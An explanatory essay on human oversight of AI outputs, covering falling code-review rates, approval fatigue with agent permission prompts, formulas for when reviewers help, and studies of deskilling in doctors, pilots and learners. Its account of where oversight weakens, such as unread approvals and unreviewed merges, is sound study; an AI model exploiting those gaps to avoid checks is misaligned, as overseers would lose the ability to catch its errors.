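Fewer errors can get through even when the reviewer catches a smaller share of them. If an AI makes ten mistakes in 100 cases and a reviewer catches half, five get through. If a better AI makes one mistake in 100 cases and the reviewer catches only a fifth, an average of 0.8 get through. The public may be safer with the second system, even though its reviewer catches far fewer errors. Whether that reviewer is still worth paying for is a separate question.

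### More code than people can review

Programmers usually submit changes to shared code as pull requests, which a colleague reviews before anyone merges them into the product. AI lets programmers write changes much faster, but colleagues still need time to read them.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) examines a company before and after it introduced a "2x" mandate to double output with AI. AI reviewers partly replaced human ones, as the share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19% to about 84%.

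Human reviewers may still have been working harder than before. If the number of pull requests doubled, as the mandate intended, then for every 100 before there were now 200. People would have reviewed 136 of those, up from 89, while the number nobody reviewed would have risen from 11 to 64.

The company's programmers did not review AI-written code more lightly than other code. Among changes by the same author in the same month, AI-written pull requests were no less likely than others to get a human review. They received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to merging. Human review therefore declined because of how the company handled its growing workload. Late in the period, it began sending pull requests through AI review and automatic approval. According to the study, the company kept up by bypassing human reviewers, who had not become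 faster.

Figures like these measure how often people reviewed code, not how many mistakes they caught. A better test is how often programmers later have to reverse or repair merged changes, which should happen more if weaker review lets more faulty code through.

Evidence from open-source projects is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analysed more than 2,000 code collections from 224 organisations that work on AI. It counted a change as reviewed if someone other than the author had formally reviewed it. The review rate was typically lower for changes with traceable AI involvement than for other changes, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points.

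That gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, suggesting that it came from a small number of very productive people. Among "fleet operators", who run many AI agents, the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024, before the analysis could detect any AI-written changes, to below 30%. That was well below the rate for other changes, with or without AI. The people who produce the most code with AI therefore seem to be the ones whose code others check least.

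*On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that 79% of the merged pull requests that a person and an AI had produced together received no review or comment from anyone else. The figure was about 87% for programmers without ownership of the code they were changing and about 61% for those with the most, although one would expect people who know the code least to receive the most scrutiny. Maintainers may have read some of these changes without commenting, so the records probably overstate how many were merged unread.

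Code that an agent submits can get more attention. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) compared pull requests from five coding agents with those from people. The agents' pull requests were merged faster on average, but those from four of the five agents also drew more comments. According to the study, the extra comments suggest that reviewers engage more actively with agents' work, though programmers may also give these agents more complex tasks, which need more discussion. Reviewers may also be more suspicious when they can see that an agent wrote the code. If a person submits AI-written code under his own name, colleagues may assume that he has already checked it.

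### Approving an agent's requests

People who use AI agents on their own have to review the agent's actions as well as its finished work. Many agents ask for permission before they run a command, change a file or send a message. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which users who face repeated requests stop paying close attention to what they approve.

A very high approval rate doesn't prove that users are approving requests without reading them, because careful users can have one too. Most requests may be harmless steps in a task that the user chose, such as opening a file or running a test. If one request in 100 would do damage, a user who refuses only the damaging ones has an approval rate of 99%, while a user who approves everything without reading it has a rate of 100%. A slightly riskier set of tasks could change the rate by more than this one-point difference between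 perfect oversight and none.

Users can also exercise judgement before any approval requests appear. A programmer may agree a detailed plan with the agent, or let it work on a copy of the code where she can easily undo any damage. She can then reasonably approve most requests quickly. A low approval rate isn't good evidence of care either, because a beginner may refuse harmless commands that she doesn't recognise.

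A developer who wants to know whether a user is paying attention needs to compare how often she approves damaging requests with how often she approves harmless ones. If the two rates are the same, her decisions aren't protecting anyone, whether she approves 60% of requests or 99%. Response time is weaker evidence. Someone who approves a long command within half a second cannot have read it, but someone who takes a minute may have been doing something else.

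## When does adding a human reviewer improve the result?

A human reviewer improves accuracy only if she corrects more mistakes than she introduces by changing correct outputs. This gets harder as the AI improves, because there are fewer mistakes to correct and more correct outputs she could wrongly change. She is more likely to help if she reviews only the cases where the AI is likely to be wrong.

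### Errors removed and errors added

Suppose an AI gives a wrong output with probability p, and a reviewer checks everything it produces. Her catch rate is c and her wrongful override rate is f. After her review, two kinds of error remain. The AI errors she missed account for p(1 − c) of all cases, and the right outputs she made wrong account for (1 − p)f. Together they give:

error rate after review = p(1 − c) + (1 − p)f

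Without her, the error rate would have been p, so her review helps only if pc is greater than (1 − p)f. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework by researchers from several fields, similarly counts oversight as effective only if it reduces both the risks from the AI and those that human intervention introduces.

This example uses the catch rates from Dratsch and colleagues' study, 19.8% for inexperienced radiologists and 45.5% for very experienced ones, and assumes that both groups wrongly override 3% of correct outputs. Because the 3% is assumed and the catch rates come from a single study with a simulated AI, the results illustrate the formula and do not predict what would happen in a clinic.

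| AI error rate | Catch rate | AI errors missed per 1,000 cases | Errors added per 1,000 cases | Error rate after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19.8% | 80.2 | 27.0 | 10.7% |
| 10% | 45.5% | 54.5 | 27.0 | 8.2% |
| 1% | 19.8% | 8.0 | 29.7 | 3.8% |
| 1% | 45.5% | 5.5 | 29.7 | 3.5% |

When the AI is wrong in 10% of cases, the better reviewer improves the result and the weaker one makes it slightly worse. When the AI is wrong in 1% of cases, either reviewer more than triples the error rate. The better one would then help only if she wrongly overrode fewer than about 0.46% of right outputs. In general, a reviewer helps only if her catch rate is more than (1 − p)/p times her wrongful override rate, where p is the AI's error rate. This multiple is 9 when the AI's error rate is 10% and 99 when it is 1%.

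At the radiologists' actual wrongful override rates of 18% to 20%, the very experienced group would have reduced the simulated AI's 30% error rate to 28.7%, and the inexperienced group would have raised it to 38.3%. Wrongful overrides should be much rarer where a reviewer needs proof, such as a pay slip that contradicts the income on a form, before changing anything.

### Unequal harms and the cost of review

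Some errors do more harm than others. Suppose the AI is wrong with probability p, and the reviewer corrects a wrong answer with probability c and overrides a right one with probability f. Let H be the harm avoided by correcting an AI error, h the harm done by a wrongful override, and k the cost of reviewing one case. Review is worthwhile if pcH is greater than (1 − p)fh + k.

Suppose a program clears scans as normal, but 1% of the cleared scans show a disease. Per 1,000 cleared scans, the better reviewer in the example would catch about 4.6 of the 10 that show disease and call back about 30 healthy people. She would add more errors than she removed, but her review would still be worthwhile, ignoring her cost, if a missed disease did more than 6.5 times as much harm as a needless call-back.

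Review can also reduce errors but cost more than it saves. If each error costs $500 and each review costs $10, the better reviewer reduces error costs by an average of $9.25 per case when the AI is wrong in 10% of cases.

For the same effort, a reviewer may catch more errors by checking many drafts quickly than by checking a few thoroughly. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes a test in which an AI reviewer looked for planted errors in drafts about company accounts. It caught 32% of them when it could look up one figure, 48% with three and 100% with nine. At those rates, nine lookups would catch about three errors if spread over nine faulty drafts, but only one if all were used on the same draft. The test used 25 faulty drafts for each number of lookups. It included no human reviewers, so people may not follow the same pattern.

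A measure of total harm also doesn't show who is harmed. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) describes a risk tool in Kentucky that was meant to reform bail. Judges ignored its recommendations for leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants, which widened the racial gap in releases. In Virginia, judges often did not follow a tool that would have lengthened young people's sentences.

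### Checking only the doubtful cases

An AI's errors are rarely spread evenly. Suppose it makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases, and some warning sign, such as low confidence, picks out 200 cases that contain 80 of the errors. The better reviewer would have these effects:

| | 200 flagged cases | 800 other cases |
|---|---|---|
| AI errors before review | 80 | 20 |
| Errors corrected | 36.4 | 9.1 |
| Errors added | 3.6 | 23.4 |
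| Net effect | 32.8 fewer errors | 14.3 more errors |

If the better reviewer checks every case, 81.5 errors remain. If she checks only the flagged cases, 67.2 remain, and she does a fifth of the work. Even the weaker reviewer, who added errors by checking everything, would reduce them from 100 to about 88 by checking only the flagged cases. Checking only flagged cases leaves fewer errors than checking everything whenever the error rate among unflagged cases is below f/(c + f), where c is the share of errors the reviewer corrects and f is the share of correct answers the reviewer makes wrong. For the better reviewer, this threshold is about 6%.

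In a fact-checking experiment, *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found that the best policy was to automate the cases where the AI was confident and give people the uncertain ones, along with the AI's prediction. Showing people the AI's predictions added negligible benefit beyond that of automating the confident cases. People also made less effort when they saw a confident prediction, so they would probably have caught few of the AI's confident mistakes if they had reviewed those cases.

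In the Swedish MASAI trial of breast screening, software sent low- and intermediate-risk scans to one radiologist and high-risk scans to two, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. Normally, two radiologists read every scan. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that among 105,915 women, the new arrangement found 6.4 cancers per 1,000, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and reduced the reading workload by 44.2% without a significant increase in false positives. Cancers that appeared between screenings, which can indicate missed cases, were 12% less common, but *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* notes that this difference was not statistically significant.

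The software also helped the radiologists interpret the scans, so the way it divided the work may not explain the whole improvement. Every scan was still read by at least one radiologist, so the trial did not test leaving low-risk scans to the software alone.

Selective review depends on how well the warning sign separates right outputs from wrong ones, which can differ between two equally accurate AI systems. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an evaluation of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.

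A warning that points to a specific problem can also save time. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulated ways of checking caseworkers' decisions on US food benefits. Choosing cases by a statistical risk score alone cost about seven times as much as combining the score with AI flags for specific discrepancies. But the simulation assumed that 80% of the flags would be right and that a reviewer could check each flag in five minutes. It also assumed that the AI could not flag income from a job the applicant had never mentioned.

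This kind of review will miss confident mistakes, so an organisation also needs to check some unflagged cases at random. Random checks measure how common errors are, though they are an inefficient way to find them. If a thorough check of 300 random cases finds no errors, the organisation can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. Because it checks only a sample, it can also spend far more time on each case. In the food-benefit programme, state auditors already re-examine a random sample of cases each month and interview the recipients again.

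### Experiments on people and AI together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. In over 95% of the human-AI systems studied, the person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

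When people alone outperformed the AI, combining the two improved performance by an average of 0.46 standard deviations over people alone. When the AI alone outperformed people, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 standard deviations compared with the AI alone.

Two tasks from the same research team illustrate the formula. In both, the AI was right 73% of the time. People detecting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI. Adding them raised the error rate from 27% to 31%, so they must have changed at least 5.5% of the AI's right answers to wrong ones. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Adding them cut the error rate from 27% to 10%, so they must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's mistakes.

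Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. Under the formula, a reviewer who is worse than the AI overall can still help if she intervenes only when she has good reason to. On average, the people in these experiments did not manage this.

Newer AI has not changed the overall pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, examined 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. Only 171 of the 1,955 results included the AI working alone, so the second figure rests on much less evidence. AI agents found the papers and extracted the results, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. This is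 encouraging for selective review, although the analysis cannot show that dividing the work caused the improvement.

### Managers who overruled a hiring test

People in real jobs have more experience and more at stake than many experimental participants. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied 15 firms that hired for low-skilled service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. An online test rated applicants green, yellow or red, but managers could hire whomever they liked. Introducing the test increased new employees' time in the job by about 25%.

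The managers who overruled the test more often made worse hires. When a manager's rate of exceptions was one standard deviation higher, new employees stayed 6% to 7% less time. Some applicants whom a manager had passed over got a job at the same firm later, which allowed a more direct comparison. Once hired, greens stayed about 14% longer, and yellows about 12% longer, than the reds whom managers had chosen ahead of them. Where the researchers had data on output, they found no sign that exceptions brought in more productive workers.

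The researchers could not see job offers, so some apparent exceptions may have occurred because a green applicant turned the job down. They also did not randomly choose which managers could overrule the test. The managers in the study generally did not supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes. Managers who work with their recruits, or who hire for more complex jobs, might do better.

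### Judges who overruled a risk score

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 62 bail judges in a large American city. A program scored each defendant's risk and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode it in 18% of 37,855 cases. Their legal aim was to release most defendants while minimising misconduct (missed court dates and new arrests).

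The researchers compared each judge with the program at the same release rate, so that a lenient judge would not look worse just for releasing more people. The judges' decisions led to 2.4 percentage points more misconduct than the program's would have. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the program, and nearly 70% made overrides that were no better than random.

The other 10% of judges did better than the program. They had no more years of experience than their colleagues, but they seemed to make better use of information the program lacked. In a survey, they put more weight on defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges put more on demographic factors such as race. Weaker judges were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing about a serious violent offence committed by someone else on release.

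The city might want to let only the better judges override the program. But even with an average of about 600 cases per judge, the estimates were generally too imprecise to identify those judges reliably.

In a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (*Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, 2024) found that a risk tool did not make bail decisions more accurate. The tool alone tended to do worse than a judge, recommending cash bail for too many people who would not have committed a crime if released without cash bail.

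The two studies used different tools and counted errors differently. The Wisconsin researchers counted unnecessary cash bail as an error, so a tool that was too strict did badly. Angelova and colleagues adjusted their tool to match each judge's release rate, which removed that disadvantage. A tool may therefore rank defendants by risk better than judges do and still recommend detention too often. In that case, a city could change the tool's threshold instead of relying on judges to correct it one case at a time.

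### Shared mistakes and unknown answers

The catch rate covers only cases where the AI is wrong, so the formula already accounts for people and AI making the same mistakes. But a reviewer's accuracy when working alone is a poor guide to the catch rate. Suppose she and the AI are each wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases. If their mistakes are unrelated, she will know the right answer in about 90 of the AI's 100 errors. If they are both wrong in 80 of the same cases, she will know it in only 20.

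People tend to treat an AI's advice as independent of their own judgment even when both draw on the same evidence. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) calls this correlation neglect. A study quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023) found that radiologists did this and also gave the AI's information too little weight relative to their own. The study concluded that unless radiologists can overcome these biases, it is best to assign each case to a person or to the AI, but rarely to a person with AI help.

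A harder problem is that an organisation often cannot find out which outputs were right. A detained defendant cannot miss a court date, so nobody knows whether the judge was right to detain him. Angelova and colleagues had to estimate the missing outcomes by comparing judges who received similar cases almost at random but released different shares of defendants. If they had relied on the best and worst possible outcomes for everyone detained, they could have said only that between 0% and 98% of judges did worse than the program. An employer that hires a few dozen people a year cannot make such an estimate from its own records.

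A reviewer's error rates can also change with her incentives. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright found that recommendations for leniency increased lenient bail decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. The results fit the idea that a recommendation changes a judge's incentives, perhaps because she expects less blame for a decision that follows it.

### Review for reasons other than accuracy

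A society may want a person to decide even if a program would make fewer errors. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) notes that people may see human decisions as more legitimate and morally better than decisions by rule. The supreme courts of Indiana and Wisconsin accepted risk scores in sentencing because judges kept their discretion, as Green describes in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. The formula can help estimate how much accuracy is lost when a person decides, but it cannot settle whether a human decision is worth that loss. In the city Angelova and colleagues studied, the loss was 2.4 percentage points of extra misconduct.

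Appeals are another reason to have a reviewer, but they do not require her to check every case in advance. They are a form of selective review in which the people affected flag the cases. If people with a real grievance are more likely to appeal, the error rate among appealed cases will be higher than average, and the reviewer will have more opportunity to correct mistakes.

Developers can also learn from review where an AI fails, provided the reviewer's changes are right. In the example with a 1% error rate, the better reviewer would correct about five wrong outputs in 1,000 and change about 30 right ones to wrong ones. About 87% of the changes would be mistakes, and a developer who used them to retrain the AI could make it worse. Fewer cases, carefully checked, would be more useful.

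## Does working with AI erode skill, and does that weaken oversight?

Many people worry that using AI makes people worse at overseeing it. This would be true if using AI made people worse at doing a task without it, and if people who were worse at the task caught fewer of the AI's errors. Several experiments have found weaker unaided performance soon after people used AI, mostly among learners. The evidence on experienced professionals is thin and disputed. Very few studies have tested whether lost skill leads to missed errors, and none appears to have followed the same people from using AI to missing its errors.

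### Colonoscopy in Poland

The best-known evidence on experienced professionals comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Detection software analyses the camera's video and draws a box around anything that looks like a growth. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which she finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to die of bowel cancer.

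Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI detection software at the end of 2021. After that, the date of each examination determined whether doctors used it. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done without it in the three months after. According to Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, the 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found adenomas in 28.4% of the 795 earlier examinations and 22.4% of the 648 later ones. The 95% interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the true fall could be small or large.

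The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists* reports that the same doctors' rate was 25.3% when they used the software. That was no better than their rate without AI a few months earlier, although the difference between 25.3% and either of the other rates could easily be due to chance.

Yuichi Mori, the study's senior author, thinks the result may also affect how we read earlier trials. A review of 44 randomised trials found a detection rate of 44.7% with AI and 36.7% without it. If some doctors in those trials had already become worse at working without AI, the trials would have exaggerated how much the software helps. Zhou thinks this is hard to support until someone checks whether the doctors had used AI before the trials.

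### Objections to the Polish study

The researchers did not randomly assign doctors to start using AI, so anything else that changed at the end of 2021 could have lowered the detection rate. The share of patients who were women fell from 62% before the software was introduced to 55% afterwards. But men in the study were more likely to have adenomas detected, so this change should have raised the later rate. The odds of finding an adenoma fell by 27% in the raw figures and by 31% after adjustment for age, sex and other characteristics. The measured differences between patients therefore do not explain the fall, though unmeasured ones might.

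Zhou's objection about time is harder to answer. Doctors search the bowel mainly while withdrawing the camera, and they find less if they hurry. The study did not report how long the withdrawals took. It included 795 examinations from the three months before the software arrived and 1,382 from the three months after, including those done with AI, so the doctors may have been busier. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, also warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

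The average number of adenomas found per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. Critics have also pointed to this lack of significance, which *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* calls difficult to reconcile with a genuine loss of skill. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because the average fell by a fifth, about the same proportion as the detection rate.

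Doctors found advanced adenomas, the ones most likely to become cancer, at almost the same rate before and after (0.062 and 0.063 per examination), so they may have missed mainly less dangerous growths. But advanced adenomas are rare, and the study could not rule out a change of nearly half in either direction.

Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any ability. They had an average of 28 years' experience, and three months of using AI on some days is a short time in which to lose a skill. They may instead have got used to waiting for the software to mark growths. Zhou cites an eye-tracking study in which people's eyes travelled less far across colonoscopy videos when they had detection software. A missed growth is just as bad for the patient either way, but a hospital might correct a habit with a few days of practice, whereas a lost ability could take much longer to rebuild.

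### A Japanese hospital and an American network

A longer study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), followed doctors at one Japanese centre for three years and found no decline. The centre had AI detection software in half of its examination rooms. The researchers matched 2,356 examinations with AI to 2,356 without it to make the patients in the two groups similar. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) gives the number of doctors as 53.

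The researchers tracked performance with a running total that moved up or down after each examination, depending on whether the doctor had done better or worse than expected. When the total is plotted, a lasting change in performance appears as a bend in the line. Doctors who started with detection rates of at least 25% kept improving in examinations without AI, while those who started lower showed no significant change.

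This study bears directly on skill loss because it measured what doctors could do without AI. It is larger than the Polish study and covers a much longer period. But all the doctors worked both with and without AI, so the study cannot show whether they would have improved more if they had never used it. They also kept practising without AI in half of the rooms, which they could not do in a hospital that put the software in every room.

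Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, accept that the Japanese results make deskilling look like less of a problem, at least in Japan. They are more worried that the software may distract doctors by drawing their attention to trivial growths and away from dangerous ones, because doctors found 31 invasive cancers in the examinations without AI and 16 in those with it. In *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese researchers answered that the cancers averaged about two centimetres across. Software that mainly helps with small growths would make little difference to finding cancers of that size, so they think the patients probably differed in some way that the matching had missed. This dispute is about what doctors see while the AI is on, so it provides little evidence about their skill without it.

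The largest trial does not settle the question either. Dominitz, Gawron and McKee (2026), in *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy*, studied 139 facilities run by the Veterans Health Administration (VA), which cares for US military veterans. The detection rate rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the 42 facilities randomly selected to receive the software, and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the other 97. The software stayed available once it arrived, and the researchers did not measure how well doctors did without it. They write that possible deskilling "remains undetermined". It may now be harder to study there, because the VA has since decided to buy the software for all its facilities.

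### Fractions and logic puzzles

Randomised experiments give better evidence of cause, but most last only minutes. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three, with 1,222 participants in total. Two used fraction problems, such as 5/6 − 1/3, and the third used reading comprehension. In the fraction experiments, some participants had GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had already given it the solutions, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. After 11 or 12 problems, the AI disappeared without warning, and everyone did three more alone.

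In the first experiment, people who had used AI solved 57% of the final problems, while those who had worked alone throughout solved 74%. The AI group also skipped more problems, 20% compared with 11%. But the researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three practice problems. People who were bad at fractions could pass that test with the AI's help, so the AI group may have contained more of them.

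The second experiment removed this flaw by testing everyone before the AI appeared, so its estimate of the gap is more trustworthy. The gap shrank to six percentage points (71% against 77%), and the difference in skipping was no longer significant.

The harm seemed to fall mainly on people who asked for answers. In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mostly used it this way, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the 77% for people who never had AI. But participants chose how to use the AI, and Liu and colleagues caution that the comparison may not show cause and effect. Their caution is supported by the results of people who had AI but said they did not use it, who solved 89%. Leaving the AI unused is unlikely to have improved their arithmetic, so they were probably more able or more motivated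 than the other participants.

Fifteen minutes of using a chatbot cannot have erased what adults knew about fractions. The people without AI had just practised on a dozen problems, while many of those with it had copied answers. The AI group had also just lost a convenient tool and earned no money for correct answers. The experiments are good evidence that people miss out on practice when they use AI and may be less willing to persist immediately afterwards, but they cannot show whether the effect would last until the next day.

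In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) paid 124 people for correct answers to puzzles in which they used clues to put six objects in order. Participants first worked alone. Then, for 20 minutes, two of the three groups could request help, and afterward everyone worked alone again. Each request revealed the correct position of one object. A solved puzzle earned one point, and each request deducted 0.1 points in one group and 0.18 in the other.

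In the final stage, all three groups were equally accurate. The group with cheap help took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for the group without help and 87 for the group with expensive help. Since the start, the cheap-help group had improved by 1.32 correct objects per minute and the group without help by 1.95. That difference passed only a lenient statistical test, so the randomised part of the experiment is weak evidence that AI held people back.

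The stronger results depend on what participants chose to do. People who spent more of their time working alone before asking for help improved more. Once the researchers took this and initial ability into account, the number of requests for help did not predict improvement. This fits the idea that AI does harm when it replaces a person's own reasoning, but people who were going to improve anyway may have preferred to try for longer first.

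Wu and colleagues also predicted each person's final performance from how they did in the middle stage. The predictions were too high for people who had used AI and slightly too low for people who had not. An employer who judges staff by the work they do with AI is likely to overestimate them too.

### What pilots forget

Pilots have worked with automation for much longer than doctors. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* summarises a 2014 study by Casner and colleagues, who found that automation had left pilots' manual flying skills largely intact, but that pilots had become worse at keeping track of the situation, diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next. Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, adds that skills such as navigating and remembering procedures fade when pilots rarely practise them.

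A pilot needs these thinking skills to notice when an automatic system has gone wrong, so a test of how smoothly she lands by hand would miss the decline that matters most for oversight. Similarly, a doctor might handle the camera as well as ever but search the bowel less thoroughly.

The American Council on Science and Health's *AI’s Potential to Help, Hinder, or Hollow Out Human Expertise* reports that a US safety notice encourages pilots to fly by hand when conditions permit, occasionally for whole departures and arrivals. If Casner and colleagues are right, pilots also need practice at navigating and diagnosing faults without the computer.

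### Losing a skill and never gaining it

The studies of doctors and pilots are about deskilling, since these people could do the work before automation arrived. Most experiments on AI concern people who are still learning. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, warns against using evidence about one group to answer questions about the other. Records of AI use at work mostly cover people who already have skills but don't test what those people can do alone, while the experiments that do include such a test mostly involve students and beginners.

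There is more evidence of harm to learners, but the results are mixed. Fan describes a randomised trial by Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 high-school students, in which access to GPT-4 raised maths practice scores by 48% but lowered scores on a later exam taken without it by 17%. Barcaui tested 120 people 45 days after they had studied a subject, and those who had used a chatbot freely scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied traditionally. Contractor and Reyes found the opposite in a supervised trial with 211 people, where access to an assistant raised unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of that gain remained a week later.

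The type of help may explain much of the disagreement. Bastani and colleagues also tested a version of GPT-4 that gave hints instead of solutions, and its users did not do detectably worse in the exam. In Contractor and Reyes's trial, the people who used the assistant to explain ideas gained the most, though they chose to use it that way.

Trainee doctors might even learn from detection software. In their reply, the Japanese researchers cite a retrospective study by Orzeszko and colleagues, which reports that trainees who began with such software later performed better colonoscopies. That would be evidence of unaided skill only if they performed those later colonoscopies without AI.

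A hospital can look for deskilling by comparing a doctor's current detection rate without AI to her rate before she began using it. This will not work for a trainee who has used AI from her first day, because she has no earlier rate. Her scores may rise steadily while remaining far below what they would have been had she trained without AI. To detect this, the hospital would need to compare her with trainees who learned without AI, and if every trainee uses it, no such group exists.

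A specialist who is out of practice also has better prospects for recovery than a beginner who never learned. She remembers what good work looks like and may notice that she is struggling, whereas the beginner has no skill to refresh and may not realise that anything is missing. Most of the BCG consultants who had used ChatGPT for data science were in the beginner's position.

### Is checking the same skill as doing?

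If AI use does lower a person's unaided performance, the effect on oversight depends on how closely checking the work resembles doing it. Colonoscopy software, for example, can draw a box around a harmless fold or fail to mark a real growth. A doctor rejects a false alarm by looking at the marked spot and judging what is there. To catch a missed growth, she has to search the rest of the bowel, just as she would without the software. If she had lost some of her ability to search, she might still reject false alarms well, but she would overlook more of the growths the software missed.

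An answer is easiest to check when a simple test can show whether it is right. Someone who can't solve a sudoku can still confirm in a minute that a finished one has no repeated numbers. Many AI outputs, such as a diagnosis or an analysis of business data, have no such test. Breakthrough Journal's *When the Machine Is Usually Right* argues that a reviewer needs her own idea of a sound answer in order to judge these outputs.

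People can also practise checking. A programmer who has stopped writing code but critically reads AI-written code every day may become slower at writing code unaided while catching a larger share of the faults in the AI's code. To get better at catching them, she would probably need to find out which faults she had missed, and many reviewers never do.

### Do people who lose skill miss more errors?

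Shen and Tamkin (2026) came close to measuring whether using AI affects the ability to check its output. They asked professional software engineers to learn an unfamiliar library (a collection of ready-made code) and randomly gave some of them AI assistance. According to Fan, the engineers with AI scored 17% lower on a later quiz and did not finish significantly faster. Wu and colleagues report that AI use impaired conceptual understanding, code reading and debugging.

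Much of reviewing AI-written code is debugging, which means finding and fixing faults. The experiment tested debugging directly, and its results suggest that AI use can weaken this checking skill. But the engineers were learning something new, so the result shows a failure to acquire skill rather than a loss of existing skill. They also answered quiz questions instead of reviewing an AI's work, so the experiment did not measure what share of an AI's errors they would catch. Engineers who stayed mentally engaged while using AI seemed to learn more, but they had chosen to work that way, so their engagement may not be the cause.

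Summarizing his own research in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Nicolas Spatola (2026) writes that people relied more over time on systems that gave direct answers than on systems that supported their thinking. When a system later gave incorrect guidance, earlier reliance made people less able to detect even obvious errors. The article gives no sample sizes or effect sizes, so it is hard to judge how much difference reliance made.

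Spatola's finding supports the worry about oversight, but it doesn't show that lost skill is the reason. People who overlook an obvious error can usually recognise it if someone points it out. They may have stopped checking because the system had been right so often. In that case, AI use would weaken oversight even if everyone kept their skills.

An experiment with 450 people, described in PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, also suggests that effort matters. Participants who received a 20-cent bonus and immediate feedback on their answers rejected 42% of the AI's faulty advice, compared with 20% without them. A small bonus cannot improve anyone's ability to reason, so many of the other participants could probably have caught more errors. The feedback may also have taught people to distrust the AI. But even with the bonus and feedback,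 participants failed to reject 58% of the faulty advice, and some may have lacked the ability to recognise it.

The gap between novice and expert radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study indirectly supports the link between skill and catching errors. But the study compared different people rather than following specialists as they lost skill, and a specialist who has lost some of her skill may not resemble a beginner. She may still know exactly what a tumour looks like but search for one less thoroughly.

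### How to test the whole chain

A proper test would measure unaided performance and the catch rate in the same people, before and after a long period of using AI. Trattner has designed part of such a study for people who check whether claims are true. He would randomly assign participants to four groups. One group would see the AI's verdict first. In another, the AI would show the evidence and ask for the person's judgement before revealing its verdict. A third would practise without AI, and a fourth would spend the time on something unrelated. After a delay, everyone would judge new claims without AI.

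The delay matters because an effect that disappears overnight is not a loss of skill. The test needs new claims because people might remember the answers to the old ones. Of the two groups without AI, one practises alone and the other spends the time on something unrelated. If AI users did better than the unrelated-task group but worse than those who practised alone, they would have learned something, but less than they could have. Trattner points out that this would not show that they had become worse. To show that, the researchers would have to compare the AI users' scores with their earlier ones.

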